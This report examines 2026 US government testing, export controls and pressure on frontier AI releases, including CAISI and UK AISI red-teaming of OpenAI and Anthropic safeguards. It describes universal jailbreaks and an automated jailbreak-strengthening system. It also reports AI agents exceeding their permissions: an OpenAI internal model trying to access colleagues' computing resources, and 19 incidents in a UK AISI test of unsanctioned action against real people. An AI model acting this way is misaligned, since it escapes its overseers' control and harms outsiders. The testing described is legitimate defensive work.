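# Government security conditions on the release of frontier AI models

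## Who can delay a model release, and by what means

In the United States, AI companies decide when and to whom they release their models, and no federal statute requires them to get government approval first. In 2026, the executive branch nonetheless changed at least two major releases of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability yet built. Officials sent an export-control letter to Anthropic, which makes Claude, and simply made a request to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They may also have intervened in ways that were not made public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and codebreaking agency, occasionally slows models before their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article doesn't name the models or give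 a source for this.

On the first day of his term, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to run safety evaluations. Fifteen months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, his White House was drawing up plans to vet new models before they reached the market. Trump had promised the opposite, but AI models had since become very good at finding security flaws in software.

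### Why release became a security question

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. An exploit is a working method of attacking a vulnerability. The software's maintainers write a patch if they find the vulnerability first, but if an attacker does, they don't know there is anything to patch.

For a long time, a shortage of skilled people limited how many software flaws attackers and defenders could find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April 7 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, gave examples of how far that had changed. The model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five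 million times without detecting the problem. These are Anthropic's own accounts of its model, though the maintainers have since patched both flaws. For many other vulnerabilities, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let outsiders check later that the company had the details in April.

Defenders and attackers look for software flaws in the same way, so a model that helps a hospital's security team find them can also help a criminal gang. A developer that wants to help defenders therefore has to decide who gets the model and how long everyone else waits, because a head start of a few weeks may be enough to patch the worst flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, but did not release it to the public.

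Mythos Preview held its lead only briefly. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its capabilities by early May. After that, one company could no longer keep those capabilities from being released by holding back its own model.

### Safeguards, and how people get around them

A developer can also release a capable model with safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and usually adds safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards, either for one behaviour (a narrow jailbreak) or for a whole class of behaviours (a universal jailbreak). Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. A red team might spend weeks trying to jailbreak a model and then tell the developer what worked.

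Classifiers work on the text of a request and cannot reliably detect the motive behind it, so a classifier strict enough to stop a criminal will also hinder someone testing their own company's network. Since October, Anthropic has therefore loosened its blocking classifiers for security professionals who qualify, in a programme with three tiers of access.

Developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May announcement from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Testing such a model can show how much harm it could help with at worst. To learn how hard an ordinary user would have to work to get that help, testers need to red-team the finished product.

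All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can keep the model and remove its safeguards.

### From internal use to general access

A frontier model can reach the public in four stages: internal use, government access, trusted-partner access and general access. Developers were already following parts of this sequence on their own when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order set out a similar sequence for models with strong cyber capabilities, but no developer has to follow it.

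A model can misbehave during internal use, when only the developer's own staff work with it. OpenAI disclosed in July that a model in internal use had pursued misaligned actions, meaning ones its operators did not want. The company then replayed a small set of those sessions with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. In one missed incident, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources. Outsiders generally learn of such incidents only if the developer discloses them.

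The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* allows for up to 30 days of government access to a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. "Access" could mean several things. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that the NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a version inside a government system, or receive it for security tests of classified networks. A developer gives up much less control if it keeps the model on its own service. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a public event in August that the agency wants "access to all the models", but he did not say whether any developer had yet given it an unreleased one.

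Trusted partners are organisations that may use a model before the public can. Anthropic announced its own list in April. Under the order, developers can choose the partners together with the government, which gives officials some influence over who gets early access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this stage as a narrower release in place of an immediate public one. A release that starts with a few chosen users and widens later is usually called a staged release.

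The last stage is general access, when any customer can use the model. The developer can still withdraw the model at this stage, as long as it keeps control of the weights. In June, Anthropic took two models offline within days of launching them.

### The agencies

Seven federal bodies have a part in release decisions. In the table, a "covered frontier model" is a model that the NSA's director designates under the order because its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

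| Body | Where it sits | Its part in model releases |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Pentagon | Helps build the classified tests; its director decides which models are covered frontier models |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department, within NIST | Tests models before and after release under agreements with developers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Runs export controls and decides which exports need a licence |
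| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | White House | Coordinates cybersecurity policy; advises the NSA's director on designations |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Advises the president on technology; its head also advises on designations |
| Treasury | Cabinet department | Speaks for the financial system; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws and helps design the testing framework |
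| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities |

Of these, the Bureau of Industry and Security has the clearest legal authority over a developer. Its export rules also cover giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export". CISA can issue binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies, not to AI companies. The other bodies mostly test, advise and coordinate.

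Officials have disagreed since the spring about who should lead. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the two were working closely together.

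CAISI's standing is unclear. It is officially the industry's main point of contact for testing, but the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings. The senator sent the letter on June 26 to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May, unless those were much shallower than red-teaming.

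In October Trump created another body, the "Super Intelligence Force," to coordinate federal work on AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, as ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The group answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

### Four kinds of pressure

Officials who want to delay or narrow a release have four kinds of pressure available:

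- A legal order makes a release unlawful without a licence, as the Commerce Department's letter of June 12 did for foreign users of two Anthropic models.
- A purchasing decision opens or closes government business to a developer, as when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that can bar a supplier from government contracts.
- Control of early access gives officials a say in which organisations use a model before the public can.
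- A request that carries no order depends on the developer's willingness to go along, as OpenAI did when it limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

These means are hard to separate in practice, because a developer that receives a polite request also knows about the orders and the contracts. The Center for American Progress, a think tank sharply critical of the president, argues in its August article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every later frontier model, making the testing framework voluntary "in name only". The order of events is consistent with this argument but doesn't show why any particular company complied. In early May, a month before the letter, people at leading AI companies told Axios anonymously that they were cooperating with the White House. They wanted to get defensive tools to defenders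 faster, but also to avoid harsher measures, which suggests that they felt some pressure before the government applied any.

### No statute requires approval

The June order states that it does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, said in July that Congress could still keep the voluntary approach or require tests before release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, finds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

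*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three proposals before Congress in early December that would let the government block dangerous models. None of them is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest towards licensing, since developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

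### Timeline, April to December 2026

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic came slightly earlier, around March.

- April 7: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations.
- May 5: CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2: Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
- June 12: The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).
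- June 26: OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6.
- June 30: The Commerce Department lifted the controls, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported.
- July: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public.
- Early August: The administration completed its voluntary testing framework, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026). It did not publish the text.
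- October 4: Trump named Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force.
- December 5: Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.
- December 6: VandeHei reported, without naming sources, that the administration had asked AI companies to pause work of this kind.
- December 8: The NSA said that it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. It did not say whether it had asked for a pause, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted the same day.

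## Government testing before release: the agreements, the results and the limits of capacity

Officials who want to delay a release on security grounds first have to find out what the model can do. Since 2024 the US government has mostly done this through voluntary agreements, under which AI companies let its scientists test models before release. The testers have found serious flaws, which the companies then fixed. But the agreements give the testers no power to hold a model back, and the government has published few of the results.

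### From two companies to five

The first agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that promised the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with the British testing body now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that neither memorandum was legally binding. According to UK AISI, by the end of the year the two institutes had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

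The agreements stayed in force after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, even though the Biden administration had presented them as building on that order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. He described the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The office kept testing models, though observers had expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding AI up, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

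Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which a spokesperson described to Axios as "ongoing". NIST attributed the changes to Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan but did not say what had changed, so it is unclear whether the two companies now give the government more or less than they did in 2024.

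The office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) explained in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Most of the office's published work still uses the name CAISI.

### What testers receive, and what they cannot do

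Besides early access and versions with fewer safeguards, the 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and these evaluators give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the office's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It does not lead the classified work. For other evaluations, it coordinates with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments.

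The testers cannot block a release. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The office also has no permanent basis in law, so an administration can rename, shrink or bypass it without asking Congress.

In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration gave CAISI only a marginal role in the decision to impose export controls and in the delay and approval of GPT-5.6. Yet CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the company took it offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The warning that led to the controls came from Amazon, which had found a way past the model's safeguards.

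CAISI can still influence a release by persuading the company or officials who have other means of pressure. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly wrote in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that under the testing set up by Trump's June order, developers can apparently override the government's objections but risk legal and financial retaliation. On this reading, a test result matters most when an official with more power acts on it.

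### What testers found in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the fullest public accounts of this work in September 2025, when each described what CAISI and UK AISI had found in its systems.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities. It first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but it then found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

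Early access from OpenAI helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, but the team attacked the released product, so an outsider with the same skills might have found the same flaws. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for them. The work shows that the office can do demanding red-teaming, which counts against VandeHei's claim that only the NSA has the skill and staff for it. It also shows that early access does not guarantee that flaws will be found early, since the flawed product was already in use.

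UK AISI needed far more help. From May 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to fix its products, change how it enforced its rules and retrain some of its classifiers.

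For this work OpenAI gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- versions of its models without some of their guardrails
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations
- accounts that its system for banning abusive users would not shut down

A real attacker would have none of this help, so OpenAI said that some of the failures would be much harder for malicious users to find. The help also makes a lack of findings more reassuring, because testers who know how a safeguard works are more likely to find its flaws. Towards the end of the testing, UK AISI could find universal jailbreaks only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off so many automated warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

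Anthropic gave both agencies several versions of its classifiers to attack, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of weakness the agencies found, some before release and some after. One universal jailbreak led the company to redesign the structure of its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak alone would not have blocked similar ones. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

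This work also depended on the company. Anthropic supplied versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so that the testers could start with the easiest target and work upwards. It gave them documents on its safeguards and known vulnerabilities, and let them see the classifiers' scores directly so that they could tell whether an attempt was getting closer to succeeding. The teams were in touch every day at critical times.

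UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this depth of access as necessary for the work, which leaves the institute vulnerable if a company withdraws it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic later kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing. This meant that UK AISI could no longer influence the model's safeguards before launch.

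Nearly everything public about these tests comes from the companies being tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is only three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts. In those posts, the companies give specifics and admit to real failures, which makes the posts more credible than ordinary publicity, but the companies chose which findings to describe. Anthropic also credits its examples to the two agencies together, so readers can't tell how much of the work was CAISI's.

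### What CAISI has published about its own evaluations

CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's list of CAISI publications contains only a handful of reports on particular models, most of them on Chinese models. Those Chinese models have open weights that anyone can download, so CAISI can test them without the developers' permission or computers.

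CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on cloud hardware it had rented. It used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which made it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not select the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

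CAISI combined the scores using a method from school testing. The method treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). This is one half when ability and difficulty are equal, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

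GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. These scores imply that DeepSeek V4 has about a 7% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. The difference came largely from benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its report, which is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own choice of tests.

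CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another open-weight Chinese model, released in June. It is more relevant to American releases because it includes CAISI's own scores for three American models. Its benchmarks include ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working exploits, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

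| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 had reportedly matched Mythos Preview by early May, but these results support that only for the puzzles, where the gap between the two models is small enough to be due to chance. Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits.

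Unlike the Chinese scores, the American scores depended on the developers, because CAISI tested versions of the American models that ordinary customers can't get. It used these versions through cloud services, with system-level safeguards such as classifiers switched off. The refusals that developers had trained into the models remained, so the scores may understate what the models could do without any safeguards.

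CAISI did measure how well safeguards held in the public versions of the American models. These models answered sensitive biological questions less often than GLM-5.2 did, and in less detail. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without openly malicious framing.

In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

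The agencies also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply more to small, poorly protected companies than to a bank.

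Moonshot was not due to release the weights until July 27, four days after the assessment came out. The agencies therefore had to test Kimi K3 under conditions set by someone else, even though the model would soon be free to download. They reported that the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

Nothing this detailed is public for unreleased American models. More is public about the British institute's work. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the institute's April evaluation of Claude Mythos showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Transformer found multiple vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none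 credited to its American partner, CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention, but the comparison suggests that it contributed less to these models' safeguards than UK AISI did.

### The NSA's test on classified systems

Some tests are possible only inside the national security agencies. In the spring of 2026, the agencies tested Claude Mythos on the government's classified systems, with Anthropic's cooperation. The result became public on June 11, when Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

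Later in June, an unnamed US official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The test took place through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, according to the official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

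By then, posts claiming that the model had "hacked the NSA" were circulating online, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who had quoted Warner in print, corrected them on June 21. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that Joshi stood by the quotation but said people had omitted its context, an authorised exercise on government networks. Tom's Hardware also reported that Mythos worked alongside other tools in the exercise, so the result doesn't show what the model could do alone.

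Warner's and the official's accounts differ on whether the model broke into systems or only found ways in, and on whether it did so for almost all of them or an unspecified number. Warner was repeating a private briefing and the official was anonymous, so neither account is strong evidence. A real break-in is plausible, because CAISI found that Mythos Preview was good at building exploits. But nobody has said publicly how many systems the agencies tested, whether the model started inside or outside the network, or how much people helped. Without those facts, the exercise supports the claim that Mythos can speed up the search for flaws in well-protected systems, but not that an outsider could use it to get into them in an afternoon.

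### Money, staff and time

CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, according to Transformer, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI Action Plan, Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. That would bring CAISI's funding roughly level with that of its British partner, UK AISI, which Transformer puts at a little under $90 million, or almost six times CAISI's current funding. Transformer also puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times the size of CAISI's.

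The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling allowed. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do what it already does, "but maybe a little bit better". More money would not oblige anyone to act on CAISI's findings.

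CAISI's staff are few but widely respected. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. In April the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, reportedly because of ties to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Fall took over and left after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Recruiting is a wider problem. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

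The NSA is in a better position. Its budget is secret, so we can't compare it in dollars, but the Brennan Center found that the agency had largely escaped the administration's cuts. CISA, which shares the work of building the government's classified benchmark, has lost a third of its staff. The NSA also has classified networks to test on and a large staff whose job is to break into computer systems. In the letter to the White House about CAISI, Budd (2026) called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and resources "world-class". But the agency's leadership was purged in 2025, which the Brennan Center thinks could make it harder for the NSA to coordinate the new testing.

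The government also has little time for testing. Trump's June order allows it 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is enough, since testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is and how to fix it, and the fix itself takes time.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the testers want to know. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, so a month is probably enough to measure what a model can do. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took about three months because each repair needed another round of attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded from their experience that long collaborations find more than one-off tests do. CAISI's agreements allow testing to continue after release, but by then the public is using the model.

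Strong models also make the testing itself risky. On July 25, 2026, UK AISI began a routine cyber test, giving the models live internet access and switching off their cyber classifiers to see their full capabilities. It later identified 19 events in which the AI agents went beyond what the test allowed. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI (2026). The rest involved models from another company, which MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) named as Anthropic. The test's instructions listed off-limits systems but did not specify how the agents could use the internet.

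UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In its incident notice, the institute described "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It has since changed its procedures. If a well-funded institute can miss such behaviour for three days, a smaller one running similar tests will need to spend a good part of its budget on containment.

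### Secrecy and the halt to publication

CAISI's results became harder to see just as officials began to rely more on testing. Days after the office announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the announcement disappeared from its website. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI's staff were ordered to take it down and given no explanation. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* cites the removal as an example of the dispute between the Commerce Department and the national security agencies over testing. The White House and the Commerce Department would not comment on the record, and nobody has shown that the dispute led to the removal.

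A broader restriction followed in June. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share its results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

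The Journal reported that the reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Some secrecy makes sense on those grounds. Publishing how testers got past a safeguard would help others do the same until the company fixed it, and criminals could use a detailed ranking of models by hacking skill to choose which one to try first. The case for secrecy is much weaker for reports that give only overall scores, or that describe flaws after they are fixed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

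The pause ended for some kinds of report. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated July 8 but includes a share valuation from July 17, so it probably came out later. The Kimi K3 results followed on July 23, and NIST's list also includes draft guidance for the industry and a report on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August. None of the model reports on the list since June is mainly about an American model. The public scores for American models appear in reports on Chinese models, for comparison.

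Senator Budd, a Republican, objected to the pause in the June letter. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports had warned American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The letter asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA. CAISI's comparison of its own results with DeepSeek's claims supports his argument, because outsiders could see which benchmarks it used and judge which figure to believe, which they can't do with a classified test. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that when the administration finished its new testing framework in August, a White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

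The NSA's director both helps to set the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, which the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, sees as a further problem. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessors from research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. This would take time and money. It would give the agencies a second opinion, but they would keep the final decision and the public still wouldn't see the results.

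## Claude Mythos Preview: the government as customer, opponent and gatekeeper

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it was already suing the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Even so, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos by April. In a separate dispute that spring, the White House reportedly objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to more organisations.

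### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic itself decided to limit the release. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the company argued Mythos Preview was too good at attacking software for a wider release. Most organisations with access used the model to scan their own systems for flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the programme for these users, a private company therefore chose which defenders got a head start.

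Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It later gave government partners access and helped secure critical software at no cost to its national security customers. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute. On April 17 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed Mythos with Bessent and Wiles at the White House. Both sides called the meeting productive.

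### The terms Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

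In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would still allow much of it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought such decisions belonged to the government. He pointed out that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprinted New York Times article.

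On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to justify together, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to military systems and the other treated it as essential to them.

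Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men gave these orders on social media.

### Two designations under two laws

On March 3, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The laws define that term differently, and the differences later mattered a great deal.

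| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information-technology product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
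| Latest ruling | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and complained that the company was increasingly hostile in the press.

The memorandum also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

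Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day after the designation, when he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. The Pentagon could still use ordinary means to stop buying Claude. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

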